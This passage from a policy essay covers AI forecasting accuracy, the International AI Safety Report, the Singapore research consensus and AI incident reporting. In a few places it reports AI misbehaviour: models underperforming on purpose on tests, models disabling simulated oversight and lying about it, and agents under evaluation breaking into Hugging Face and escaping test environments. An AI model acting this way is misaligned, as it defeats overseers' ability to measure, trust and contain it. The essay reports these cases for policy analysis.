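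Panellists also forecast the time horizon measured by METR, a non-profit evaluator. This is the length of software task, in hours of a human expert's work, that a model can finish at a given success rate. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. That exceeded the public's year-end forecast less than three weeks after the survey opened, and was 18 minutes short of the experts'. The survey stayed open for three more days, so a few respondents may have seen the new figure before answering, which would make the experts' foresight look better than it was. Experts forecast an eight-hour horizon for 2030 and superforecasters for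 2028. Eight hours is less than one and a half doublings beyond Mythos, which had itself doubled the previous record.

The coding forecast became outdated even faster. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best model would score 14% in 2026 on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. The experts did underestimate progress, but by less than the scores suggest. A comment under the post pointed out that the set had only 15 problems. Four earlier models had together solved three of them, and GPT-5.2 solved five. The difference was two problems, so the miss reflects the benchmark's small size as much as the experts' judgement.

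In the LEAP survey that closed in June 2026, the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the public gave 35%. Superforecasters were more worried than experts here, although such an event is far milder than an existential catastrophe. The death threshold is close to the one in California's and New York's laws, but the damage threshold is a hundred times higher, so the 62% doesn't measure how often those laws would apply.

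Panellists then considered a catastrophe in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of the world's people within a five-year period. The median expert puts the chance of this happening by 2050 at 1% if AI progresses slowly and 5% if it progresses rapidly. These are conditional forecasts, which are probabilities given that some other event happens, so they do not show that slowing AI down would cut the risk by four-fifths. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* gives an electoral example. If voters turn to the Democrats because the economy is already failing, a Democratic win will predict a bad economy without having caused it. Similarly, a world of rapid AI progress might also be one where governments are racing each other and have dropped their safety rules. The race would then cause some of the extra risk, and that part would remain if only the technology slowed.

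### Putting a number on biological risk

Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence to estimate AI's contribution to biological attacks, but in a 2025 study the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 top generalist forecasters to estimate it. The institute also asked for the probability that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and the median expert said 0.3%.

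The participants then estimated the probability again, assuming that AI had acquired particular abilities. If models matched the best team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, SecureBio's exam in fixing laboratory problems, the median expert's estimate rose to 1.5%. If AI enabled half of all non-experts to synthesise living influenza virus, the estimate was 1.25%. Experts then assumed that developers kept their strongest models closed and protected them against jailbreaks (tricks that get round a model's refusals), and that the law required companies selling made-to-order DNA and RNA to screen their customers and orders. In the influenza scenario, those safeguards lowered the estimate from 1.25% to 0.4%.

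Most of the experts expected models to match the virologists only after 2030. When the institute checked with SecureBio, it found that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. By the experts' own reasoning, the annual risk should now be about 1.5%. A later survey suggests that forecasters don't believe this. After o3's result, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists about a similar outbreak in 2028, and the median estimate was again 0.3% (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*). The two surveys had different respondents, and some in the second may not have heard about o3. It is also possible that the original experts overestimated how much a test score matters, and gave a higher estimate for the hypothetical case than they would have given for the real one.

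Parry and colleagues could draw on a randomised trial, which is better evidence than a written test. Active Site, a non-profit, had 153 novices spend eight weeks attempting laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Some had only the internet, while others also had language models from summer 2025, including some with their biosecurity safeguards removed. Before the results came out, the median forecaster predicted that 12% of the internet-only group and 27% of the group with models would complete all three core tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. If the groups were of about equal size, that is five people against four, so the trial can't rule out a modest benefit, but it shows no sign of the doubling that forecasters expected. The virologists were furthest off, predicting 30% and 40%, and the superforecasters were closest, predicting 8% and 16%.

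Among the forecasters who returned for a second survey, the median estimate of outbreak risk then fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Only 26 of the 65 lowered their own estimate, while 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. Forecasters had also estimated the risk if a repeat of the trial found 25% success with models and 5% without, and their median was 0.7%.

Together with the benchmark results, the trial suggests that panels underestimate how well models will do on tests and may overestimate how much high-scoring models help untrained people in a laboratory. The evidence for the overestimate is weak because it comes from a single trial, which used models that are now well behind the frontier.

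### From a probability to a rule

A legislator could use the biological forecasts to decide whether a screening law is worth its cost. If the government values each life saved at $10 million, an epidemic that kills 100,000 people costs $1 trillion, and reducing the annual risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth $1 billion a year. Reducing it from 1.25% to 0.4% is worth $8.5 billion a year, before counting larger epidemics. Safeguards that achieve this reduction for less than $8.5 billion a year would be worth their cost.

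But the $8.5 billion applies only if AI lets half of all non-experts make influenza. If the legislator thinks there is a 10% chance of that, the expected benefit is $850 million. The 0.2% estimate that forecasters gave after Active Site's trial implies that the benefit is at most $2 billion, because a rule can't remove more risk than exists. These sums count deaths worldwide, while a national treasury may count only domestic deaths.

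The uncertainty matters less for some rules than for others. A $300 million screening law is worth its cost if it removes 15% of the 0.2% risk, and it is also worth it on the more alarming forecast. Rules that cost $5 billion are worth it only if one believes that AI is about to turn ordinary people into competent virologists. A legislator who distrusts every number here can still ask how large the risk would have to be to justify a rule, and then judge whether the real risk is plausibly larger, which is much easier than estimating the risk itself.

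The conditional forecasts also suggest where rules could set capability thresholds. If forecast risk jumps once models have a certain ability, that is a reason to put a threshold there. The study covered thirteen such capability scenarios, so a developer could use them to compare possible thresholds, provided the experts' hypothetical forecasts are more accurate than their past ones.

### Open crowds, AI forecasters and written scenarios

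Metaculus, a public forecasting site, combines probabilities that anyone can submit and revise. Its forecast for AGI has drawn nearly 2,000 people. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that as of February 2026 they gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and 50% by 2033, and that the forecast has come down from a median of 50 years. The 2033 date is 17 years earlier than the median year on LEAP's panel, even though LEAP's year assumes that AGI arrives at all. Some of the gap probably comes from LEAP's stricter definition. The Metaculus crowd is also self-selected, and people who choose to forecast AGI may well expect it sooner than others do. An advantage of Metaculus is that its forecast can change on the day of a surprising result, while a panel has to wait for its next survey.

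AI systems have started to compete on Metaculus, and in September 2026 one won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found that Metaculus's ten professional forecasters led a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap that chance could easily explain. A team of all 274 bots finished 12 points behind the professionals. Pooling forecasts helps when the forecasters are good, but adding weak ones can make the combined forecast worse.

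A government office could use such systems to ask thousands of conditional questions that no human panel would have time to answer. But according to Astral Codex Ten, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. AI systems also share human forecasters' blind spot. In summer 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics that year, which Astral Codex Ten counts among their failures. It also reports that prompting a system to adopt the views of people who expect fast progress doesn't help, because the system raises every AI-related number without working out what those views imply.

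In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small team, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which AI automates programming, then AI research, and soon afterwards surpasses humans at nearly everything. A scenario this detailed is very likely to be wrong somewhere. If it has ten steps and each has an 80% chance given the ones before, the chance that all ten happen is about 11%. But the detail lets readers see exactly which step they reject, and it gives organisers of emergency rehearsals a script. The scenario also included dated predictions. Early in 2026 the project graded those for 2025 and estimated that progress on the quantitative measures was very roughly 65% of the scenario's pace, with most of the qualitative predictions on schedule.

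At 65% of the scenario's pace, a year of its events would take about 18 months, and those from the end of 2027 would happen around the middle of 2029. This assumes a constant ratio, which there is some reason to doubt because AI research in the scenario speeds up as AI does more of the work. The project also graded its own predictions, but the result is still useful alongside the panels' record. Together they support little more than the conclusion that AI progress in 2025 was slower than in one of the most aggressive published scenarios and faster than most experts and superforecasters predicted.

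The project now also maintains a numerical model that forecasts when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, meaning an AI so useful for programming that the leading AI company would sooner lose its human software engineers than stop using it. The model uses METR's time horizons to estimate how much computing power and research progress such a system would need. By August 2026 the project's forecast dates had moved slightly earlier, according to its *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026). LEAP's panellists also look at METR's time-horizon chart, so agreement between the two forecasts would be weaker evidence than it seems. If good results on METR's software tasks turn out to be a poor guide to performance in real work, both forecasts will be wrong.

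### What a policymaker can take from the numbers

Forecasts are most useful for the next year or two and for things that somebody will measure. Even then, a policymaker should probably assume that AI will reach a given test score sooner than the median expert predicts. People disagree about how large this correction should be. Some think the misses since 2022 are correlated and amount to one error, so forecasters who adjust for it may overshoot. Others think the method is at fault. Good forecasters usually start from how often something has happened before and adjust a little, which may work badly for a technology whose developers keep multiplying the computing power behind it. The evidence so far fits the second view somewhat better, because forecasters kept underestimating test scores in 2025 and 2026, after several earlier misses had become public.

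Accuracy on short-term questions doesn't show whose estimates of catastrophic risk to believe. In the 2022 tournament, the institute found almost no correlation between how well people did on the 38 resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risk. Experience won't settle the matter soon either. If the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic is 0.3%, the chance of a decade without one is 97%, and if the annual risk is 1.5%, the chance is still 86%. Ten years without an epidemic would therefore barely favour the lower estimate. Over fifty years the chances would be 86% and 47%, so fifty years without one would be stronger evidence, but it would come much too late to inform laws written now. Climate scientists have large datasets and complex models for long-range predictions, but *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks* notes that AI research has no widely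 accepted method for long-term forecasting. That is part of the reason for the International AI Safety Report, which assesses the evidence directly.

A policymaker can't cite a panel's median estimate as the actual risk, because another group of serious people may give an estimate a hundred times higher or lower. But they can cite the panel to show that informed people consider a danger plausible, and they can ask what the safeguards would be worth at both the lowest and highest estimates.

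Dates are the weakest part of these forecasts, and a rule can often do without them. In early 2025, experts expected models to start matching top virologists in 2030. A law written then to require stronger safeguards from 2030 would have come years late, while one triggered by the test result would have taken effect that April. The choice of test matters, though, because in Active Site's trial the models of summer 2025 gave novices no detectable help. A laboratory trial is closer to the harm than a written exam and makes a better trigger, but it is slow. Active Site's trial took eight weeks to run, and OpenAI released GPT-5.2 before forecasters had finished assessing what the older models could do.

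## Building a shared scientific account of the risks

A legislator who has to choose between a written exam and a laboratory trial as the trigger for a rule needs to know what each has shown so far. Expert assessments collect that evidence. Forecasters put probabilities on specific events, and their accuracy can be checked once the outcomes are known. Assessors judge the quality of existing studies, what the studies support together, and where competent people still interpret them differently. Nobody can give an assessment a Brier score, but new evidence can make it out of date, and in AI that can happen within months.

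### How the International AI Safety Report is made

The governments that met at Bletchley in 2023 asked for the *International AI Safety Report*, and Britain does much of the work to produce it. Britain's AI Security Institute shares the secretariat with Mila, the Quebec institute where the report's chair, Yoshua Bengio, is based. More than 30 people write the text, mostly from universities, research institutes and non-profits, and none lists a frontier developer as an employer.

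Outside specialists read the early drafts. According to Bengio and colleagues, the writers then send a combined draft to the Expert Advisory Panel, to which 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a member. Senior advisers such as Geoffrey Hinton and the economist Daron Acemoglu also comment, as do 18 companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, and about 30 civil society organisations. The reviewers listed as civil society include NASSCOM, the trade association of India's software industry.

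In the International AI Safety Report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, the writers decide which comments to use, and no government can veto a sentence. By contrast, governments approve the summaries of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) line by line, which gives them a stake in the text and a chance to weaken it. Bengio's arrangement protects the writers better but commits governments to less. Under a disclaimer, the text doesn't necessarily represent the views of the governments, of any contributor or of Bengio, so a government can nominate a panellist and then ignore the findings. The 29 countries behind the second edition include China but not the United States, which supported the first edition and where companies develop most frontier models.

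The first edition of the International AI Safety Report came out in January 2025. The second came out in February 2026 and uses evidence up to December 2025. Between the two, the report's team released short Key Updates on capabilities in October and on risk management in November. The 2026 edition covers only "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and leaves out bias, environmental damage, privacy and copyright, which the first edition had covered.

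### What is established and what is disputed

For some risks, the harm is well documented but its size is disputed. Bengio and colleagues report that scammers clone voices to extract money, and that criminal groups and state-associated attackers use general-purpose AI in their operations. In one competition, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. It is unclear whether attackers or defenders will gain more from this ability. Nobody has reliable figures on how often people use AI-generated content to defraud or abuse others, because most of the evidence comes from incident databases.

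Economists disagree more about AI's future effects on jobs than about its present ones. Studies in the United States and Denmark found no link between an occupation's exposure to AI and its overall employment, while several others found falling employment among early-career workers in the most exposed occupations. Some economists expect new jobs to make up for lost ones, and others expect lower wages and fewer jobs. Bengio and colleagues trace much of this disagreement to different views on whether AI will eventually do nearly all tasks more cheaply than people, and whether new kinds of work will appear. This explanation is helpful because it shows readers what would settle the dispute.

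Elsewhere they often write only that experts disagree, so a reader can't tell whether the experts split evenly or 19 to one. Forecasting panels routinely report this kind of detail.

The findings on testing matter most for rules that rely on capability thresholds. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap": a model's test results before release don't reliably predict how useful or dangerous it will be afterwards. Models also now distinguish tests from real use more often. In some experiments, models scored lower than usual on capability tests after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions. A law that takes effect when a model passes a test would have worked well for the virology exam, but it depends on the model performing as well as it can.

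Loss of control is the most disputed risk. Bengio and colleagues define it as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. They say this would require sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment environment that allows it. Experts disagree about which capabilities would be enough. In one laboratory study, models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about having done so. But Bengio and colleagues concluded in February 2026 that current systems lacked the capabilities to cause a loss of control, partly because agents still lost track of long tasks.

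### When to act on weak evidence

Bengio and colleagues describe an evidence dilemma in which acting early on weak evidence and acting late on strong evidence both have drawbacks. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) reports a version from the UN's scientists that includes only the drawback of waiting, which is that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear.

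The difficulty of the dilemma depends on whether a mistake can be undone. A government can repeal a reporting duty that turns out to be pointless, with only some paperwork wasted. But once a developer releases an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone may download, nobody can recall it. The case for acting on weak evidence is therefore much stronger for open-weight models than for equally capable models that their developers can withdraw. AI-generated child sexual abuse material poses hardly any dilemma, because the harm is plain, though governments lack a good count of it.

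### Four versions of 2030

Bengio and colleagues can't say how fast AI will improve, so they recommend planning for several outcomes. They use four scenarios that the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, developed with expert advice.

| Scenario | AI systems in 2030 | How it comes about | Historical parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Do many tasks that take people hours, but unreliably and with a lot of human help | Current methods hit limits, or investment falls sharply | Passenger aircraft, whose speed levelled off at about 500 knots |
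| Progress slows | Work as useful assistants that can operate a computer, but can't robustly learn new skills | Scaling brings smaller gains, and investors see lower returns | Antibiotic discovery after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | Complete many month-long professional tasks in digital environments under high-level direction | Larger training runs and new algorithms, with no substantial limit on computing power or data before 2030 | Moore's law for computer chips |
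| Progress accelerates | Match or surpass people at cognitive work, though mostly not at physical work | Algorithmic breakthroughs, and AI contributes more and more to its own development | DNA sequencing from 2000 to 2020 |

Bengio and colleagues call all four plausible but don't assign them probabilities. The closest thing to a probability comes from a pilot survey in which AI forecasting experts gave a 20% chance, and superforecasters an 8% chance, that six years of progress would be compressed into two within the next few years.

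A crude extrapolation falls in the third row. The length of software task that AI can finish 80% of the time has a cited doubling time of about seven months. METR's figure for Mythos in May 2026 was about three hours. A working month is about 170 hours, or nearly six doublings away, so AI would reach month-long tasks in late 2029. This probably overestimates AI's progress, since METR's tasks are clearly specified software problems and the scenario covers many kinds of professional work. But as the previous section showed, extending a trend has done about as well as asking experts.

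Scenarios help policymakers check whether a policy depends on one view of the future. Screening orders for synthetic DNA makes sense in every row of the table, but a large programme to retrain office workers would be mostly wasted in the first row and might be far too small in the last.

The assessment by Bengio and colleagues appears to underestimate how far the computing power needed for a given AI performance could fall. They estimate that better algorithms cut this requirement by two to six times a year, and that at the upper end of this range, models could match the same capabilities with 10 to 100 times less computing power by 2030. But a sixfold gain every year for four years comes to about 1,300 times. A reduction of 10 to 100 times fits a gain of two or three times a year. The difference matters for any rule that applies only above a fixed amount of training compute, because dangerous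 models could fall below the threshold much sooner than the assessment implies.

### Agreeing on research across rival countries

Singapore convened scientists in April 2025 and again in May 2026 to agree on which safety problems most need work. Casper and Mindermann (2026) drew the starting proposals for *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* partly from Bengio's assessment, sent them to all attendees, and revised the text over several rounds to keep the points of broad agreement. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed. Everyone took part as an individual, including Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum and Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Lab, who sat on the steering committee, and contributors on the staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei.

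Rivals can agree on this because Casper and Mindermann leave out policy and look for "areas of mutual interest", where a company gives up little by sharing with competitors. They compare this to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but collaborate on safety information. In AI, such areas could include thresholds for unacceptable risk and methods for verifying commitments.

The 2025 edition covered assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems and controlling systems after release. In 2026 the group added societal resilience, which means preparing for the failures and misuse that prevention doesn't stop. It also published a companion report on AI agents, which lists ten principles such as giving an agent only the access it needs and making sure people can interrupt it.

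Although the group calls its topics priorities, it doesn't rank them. Its guide for policymakers covers seven areas, from cyber misuse to mental health, and lists urgent research for each. A funder who could support only two projects would get little help choosing them. Casper and Mindermann also concede that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, so research won't be enough unless developers have stronger reasons to use the results.

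The Singapore text also does not independently confirm Bengio's assessment. Bengio and three of his senior advisers (Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang) sit on the Singapore steering committee, and Casper wrote for both texts. This overlap helps keep terms consistent, but if a minister finds the same claim in both, it probably came from the same people.

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly added a 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, co-chaired by Bengio and the Nobel Peace Prize laureate Maria Ressa. The panel published a preliminary report in July 2026. According to the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), it then published a brief in September on an incident in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

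### What governments did with the texts

Governments have mostly used the assessments as background. The Australian industry department, for example, hosts a page on the work of Bengio and colleagues that names Australia's panellist, Liming Zhu, and its reviewers from civil society and industry. It is hard to trace any rule to the assessment, partly because it contains no recommendations for governments to follow.

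The UN has given its panel a more formal audience, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. All 193 member states met in Geneva in summer 2026 for the first Dialogue, with the panel's report to inform them, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). At the General Assembly in September, more than 20 countries declared in an open letter that AI must stay under human control and asked members to explore creating an international institution to govern it. Donald Trump told the same Assembly that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI, according to Center for AI Safety's *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI*. The United States and China set up a dialogue on AI risks and a channel for incidents that month, but made no agreement about slowing development.

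Scientists also had to compete with companies for governments' attention. When the Security Council discussed AI that month, Bengio was the only invited speaker from outside the industry, according to *Everyone involved, no one in charge*, an opinion piece in IPS Journal. The piece also criticizes the meeting for ignoring AI's effects on work and inequality.

### Criticisms and replies

The most common complaint is that assessments are slow. The IPCC took nearly a decade to launch and two more years to publish its first report. Bengio's group was much quicker, but Bengio, Clare and Prunkl admit in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that one report a year is not enough, which is why they added the Key Updates. The 2026 edition still aged quickly. It put the 80% time horizon for software tasks at about 30 minutes and projected that the trend would reach tasks of several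 hours by 2027 or 2028. METR measured Mythos at just over three hours in May 2026. At a doubling every seven months, that increase should have taken about a year and a half, although measurement error may explain some of the increase.

The February judgement on loss of control became outdated just as quickly. Bengio and his colleagues had listed three conditions for it: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. They thought the capabilities were missing. After the July breach of Hugging Face, Bengio said on behalf of the UN panel that all three conditions had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". The two judgements conflict less than they seem to, because the UN panel defines loss of control more loosely, as any case where people can't reliably direct, constrain or stop a system. People did stop the agents in July, so the breach fits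 the UN panel's definition far better than the February one.

The UN panel published its brief about ten weeks after the breach, though only as an advance unedited version. A scientific body can therefore move fast when it takes on a single event. As *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks* explains, researchers at the Carnegie Endowment and Oxford had instead proposed that the UN build agreement among governments slowly while another body reported quickly on extreme risks.

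Critics also say that a consensus text blurs minority warnings. Russell, one of Bengio's senior advisers, told a conference in November 2026, "We are already seeing significant loss of control events happening", according to Hindustan Times' *'Significant loss of control': Stuart Russell's warning about AI agents rings true*. This is blunter than any conclusion in the February report. But Russell spoke after the Hugging Face breach, so his remark isn't evidence that anyone toned down his views in February. The report's writers didn't need government approval, which is a reasonable safeguard against views being toned down.

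The Singapore text also shows that consensus doesn't always favour the mildest view. Rival companies and countries agreed to Casper and Mindermann's statement that a major AI-enabled biological attack "may be possible within months or years". Yet Bengio and colleagues had found it difficult to assess how far material barriers still hold attackers back, and Active Site's trial with models from summer 2025 found no detectable help for novices. The text may have left out doubters' views instead. Publishing the spread of contributors' views beside each main finding would show both milder and more alarming opinions, and the Forecasting Research Institute already does something similar with its panels.

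The criticism that defenders answer least well is that assessors can't compel anyone to give them data. Companies produced 51 notable AI models in 2023 and universities 15, and a review of major developers found that they published almost nothing about their models' impacts. Companies that review Bengio's draft can correct its mistakes, but nobody can make them add what they know. Defenders reply that governments can use a careful list of gaps to decide what to ask for, and Bengio and colleagues include one for each topic. Casper and Mindermann go further and call for secure facilities where outsiders can test models, and for hardware that lets a company prove it has kept a promise without revealing trade secrets, but both are still research proposals. The UN panel could assess the July breach in detail because OpenAI and Hugging Face had explained what happened and independent researchers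 had examined the agents' behaviour. If the companies had kept quiet, the panel would have had very little to work with.

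## Recording incidents and sharing threat information

Few AI failures are examined as closely as the break-in at Hugging Face was. Outsiders usually learn about failures from newspapers, and two public databases collect those stories in searchable form. Other dangers are kept out of the newspapers because publishing them would help attackers, as with a prompt that gets a chatbot to explain how to grow a pathogen. Since March 2025, six large developers have had an agreement to share this kind of information privately.

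### One report in the AI Incident Database

Sean McGregor started the AI Incident Database with sponsorship from Partnership on AI, and it launched in 2020. He took the idea from aviation, which became much safer as the industry studied its accidents. According to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), the database's intended users are mainly product managers, risk officers and engineers, who can look up how similar products have failed.

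Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, describes a scam that followed the American fabric retailer Joann's bankruptcy filing in January 2025. Scammers set up websites that copied Joann's branding and advertised deep discounts. Shoppers entered their card details and received nothing. Cybersecurity experts said that AI tools make such scams far easier, because a criminal can clone a real site in minutes and publish dozens of versions.

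Suppose someone reads about the fake shops and submits the article to the AI Incident Database. An editor then decides whether it belongs there. The database defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system "is implicated". The word "alleged" matters because the editor can't inspect the scammers' computers to find out whether they used AI to build these particular sites. The claim that they did is stronger than the claim that AI makes this type of scam easier. The editor has to judge from the reporting whether AI was involved enough, using a set of rules that has grown as awkward cases came up.

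The editor also has to decide whether the story is new. If the database already has an entry for the Joann sites, the editor adds the article to it as another report. If not, the editor gives the incident its own number, and the record credits the person who first submitted it. By 2024 the database held more than 750 incidents and more than 3,000 reports, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024). Having several reports on an incident gives readers different viewpoints on events whose facts people often dispute. In the original design, described in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020), incidents had numbers but no titles, partly because companies and non-profits would have struggled to agree on the wording.

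If scammers later do the same to another bankrupt retailer, the editor can record it under the first incident as a "variant", a separate event with similar causes and harms. Without variants, editors would need thousands of entries for a chatbot that gives thousands of similar bad answers. The drawback is that one incident number may stand for a single injury or for thousands of bad answers.

Matching new reports to old incidents takes longer as the database grows. To help its maintainers, *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) proposes software that finds the existing incidents closest in meaning to a new report.

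Finally, the incident can be classified under two independent taxonomies, one for the harm and one for the system's purpose, technical method and failure. The Joann sites fit the first easily because people lost money, but they fit the second badly because any AI involved worked as the scammers intended. The editors conclude in their 2024 paper that some uncertainty in incident reports is unavoidable, and they suggest ways to make the process more robust.

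Joann could add its own account through a form that the AI Incident Database provides for anyone directly or indirectly involved in an incident. *Introducing AI Incident Responses* explains that the database added the form because the security industry had long had ways for organisations to report their own incidents and AI had none.

### The OECD's automated monitor

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses software to scan news articles in several languages, group those about the same event and classify each event. Users can filter events by industry, type of harm, who suffered it and how autonomous the system was. The monitor would probably pick up the Joann scam even if no reader reported it.

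The OECD defines an AI incident as an event, or series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to one of four harms. These are harm to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights or of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment. The OECD defines a hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but didn't, so it counts as a hazard.

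The two databases therefore treat the same near miss differently. If a hospital's AI system recommends ten times the correct dose and a nurse notices in time, the AI Incident Database would record an incident and the OECD would record a hazard. The OECD's definition of harm is also very broad, so a fatal crash and a breach of copyright each count as one incident.

In February 2025 the OECD published a common reporting framework meant to let countries describe incidents in the same terms. Its 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory, cover the event, the harm, the people affected, the economic setting, and the system's data, model and task. A government can adopt the framework and add whatever its own law requires. A journalist who writes about a biased hiring tool rarely knows what data its developer trained it on, so a complete report usually has to come from the developer, and the framework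 gives developers no reason to write one.

### What the counts can't show

The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up 55% from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI. The annual figure had stayed below 100 until 2022. Editors still add older incidents, so the totals for past years keep changing.

It would be a mistake to conclude that AI became 55% more dangerous. The number of recorded incidents, *N*, depends on three things:

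$$N = U \times r \times q$$

Here *U* is how much people use AI, *r* is the number of harmful events per use, and *q* is the share of those events that end up in the database. If use doubled between 2024 and 2025 and *q* stayed the same, then harmful events per use fell by 22%. If use and *r* both stayed the same, the whole increase came from better coverage. Nobody measures *U* or *q*, so it is impossible to tell these cases apart from the count alone. Aviation does measure use, and the AI Incident Database notes that air travel deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970. Self-driving cars are one of the few AI products with a similar measure, since their operators can log every mile.

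Databases also differ greatly in the share of events they record. Stanford HAI reports that the OECD's monitor found 435 incidents in January 2026 and averaged 326 a month over six months. At that average it would record about 3,900 a year, nearly eleven times the AI Incident Database's total for 2025. Most of that gap must come from how the two projects collect and define incidents. Using editors is slower and produces better records, but it favours English-language media and highly visible cases.

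Both projects depend on what journalists cover. When Grok, xAI's chatbot, praised Adolf Hitler in July 2025, screenshots spread within hours and the *New York Times* soon reported the story. A scoring system that wrongly rejects benefit claims leaves nothing similar to share, and the people it rejects may never learn that software was involved. Journalists also now look for an AI angle in scams they would once have reported simply as fraud, which raises the incident count even if the number of scams stays the same.

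A survey can roughly estimate what share of organisations have AI incidents, because it also counts those that had none. The AI Index and McKinsey asked business leaders in 2024 and 2025 whether their organisations had experienced AI incidents, and 8% said yes in both years. Among the organisations that had, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%, while the share with one or two fell from 42% to 29%. The remaining group, which would include any with more than five, shrank from 28% to 21%, so the average may not have risen much. These figures are self-reported and leave out China, and companies can't report incidents they didn't notice. Still, the trend appears flatter than in the databases.

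The databases are more useful for finding cases than for measuring trends. One well-documented failure shows that something can go wrong, and a product manager who finds three such failures in the same kind of product has good reason to delay a launch. How often such failures happen is unknown. The editors also work mostly from press reports, whereas an air crash investigator can examine the wreckage and listen to the cockpit recording.

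### Why pilots report their own mistakes

Airlines and regulators also learn from mistakes that don't cause accidents. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting programme in 1975. The next year it gave NASA the job of receiving the reports, since pilots would be more candid with an agency that couldn't take away their licences.

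NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System gives pilots an incentive to report their own mistakes. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule, for example by straying into restricted airspace, and reports it within ten days can normally avoid a fine or suspension, even if the FAA learns of the violation some other way. This protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents or pilots whom the FAA found in violation during the previous five years. FAA rules also bar the agency from using the reports in enforcement cases, except those involving accidents or crimes. NASA removes names, puts the text in a public database and issues alerts about urgent hazards.

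Even so, NASA warns that the reports it receives can't show how often a problem occurs, because people choose whether to send them. The 81-fold improvement is calculated from deaths and passenger miles, which airlines can hardly hide. Near-miss reports help explain why accidents happen, but a separate, compulsory record is needed to show whether accidents are becoming rarer.

No organization plays NASA's role for AI. An engineer who sees an AI agent escape its test environment will probably tell a manager, and the company then decides who else to tell. If the company fills in the AI Incident Database's response form, it publishes its account under its own name and gets no protection from regulators or lawsuits. A government could not simply copy the FAA's bargain either. Pilots mostly fear one agency, which can promise not to punish them, but AI developers also fear customers, courts, rivals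 and the press, and a regulator can waive only its own penalties.

*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), recommends a federated framework with mandatory, voluntary and citizen reports, a standard classification and an investigative safety board. Combining the three kinds of report makes sense because each would bring in cases that the others miss. Companies would have to disclose serious harm that they might prefer to hide, staff could volunteer near misses, and members of the public could report harm that the company doesn't know about.

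CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reports that on 12 November 2026 the US task force discussed how operators of critical infrastructure might disclose attacks and weaknesses without fear of legal consequences. It also discussed national standards under which AI developers would report safety incidents. According to the same story, developers had often disclosed agent breakouts weeks or months late, in some cases only after independent researchers discovered them.

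### The Frontier Model Forum's private agreement

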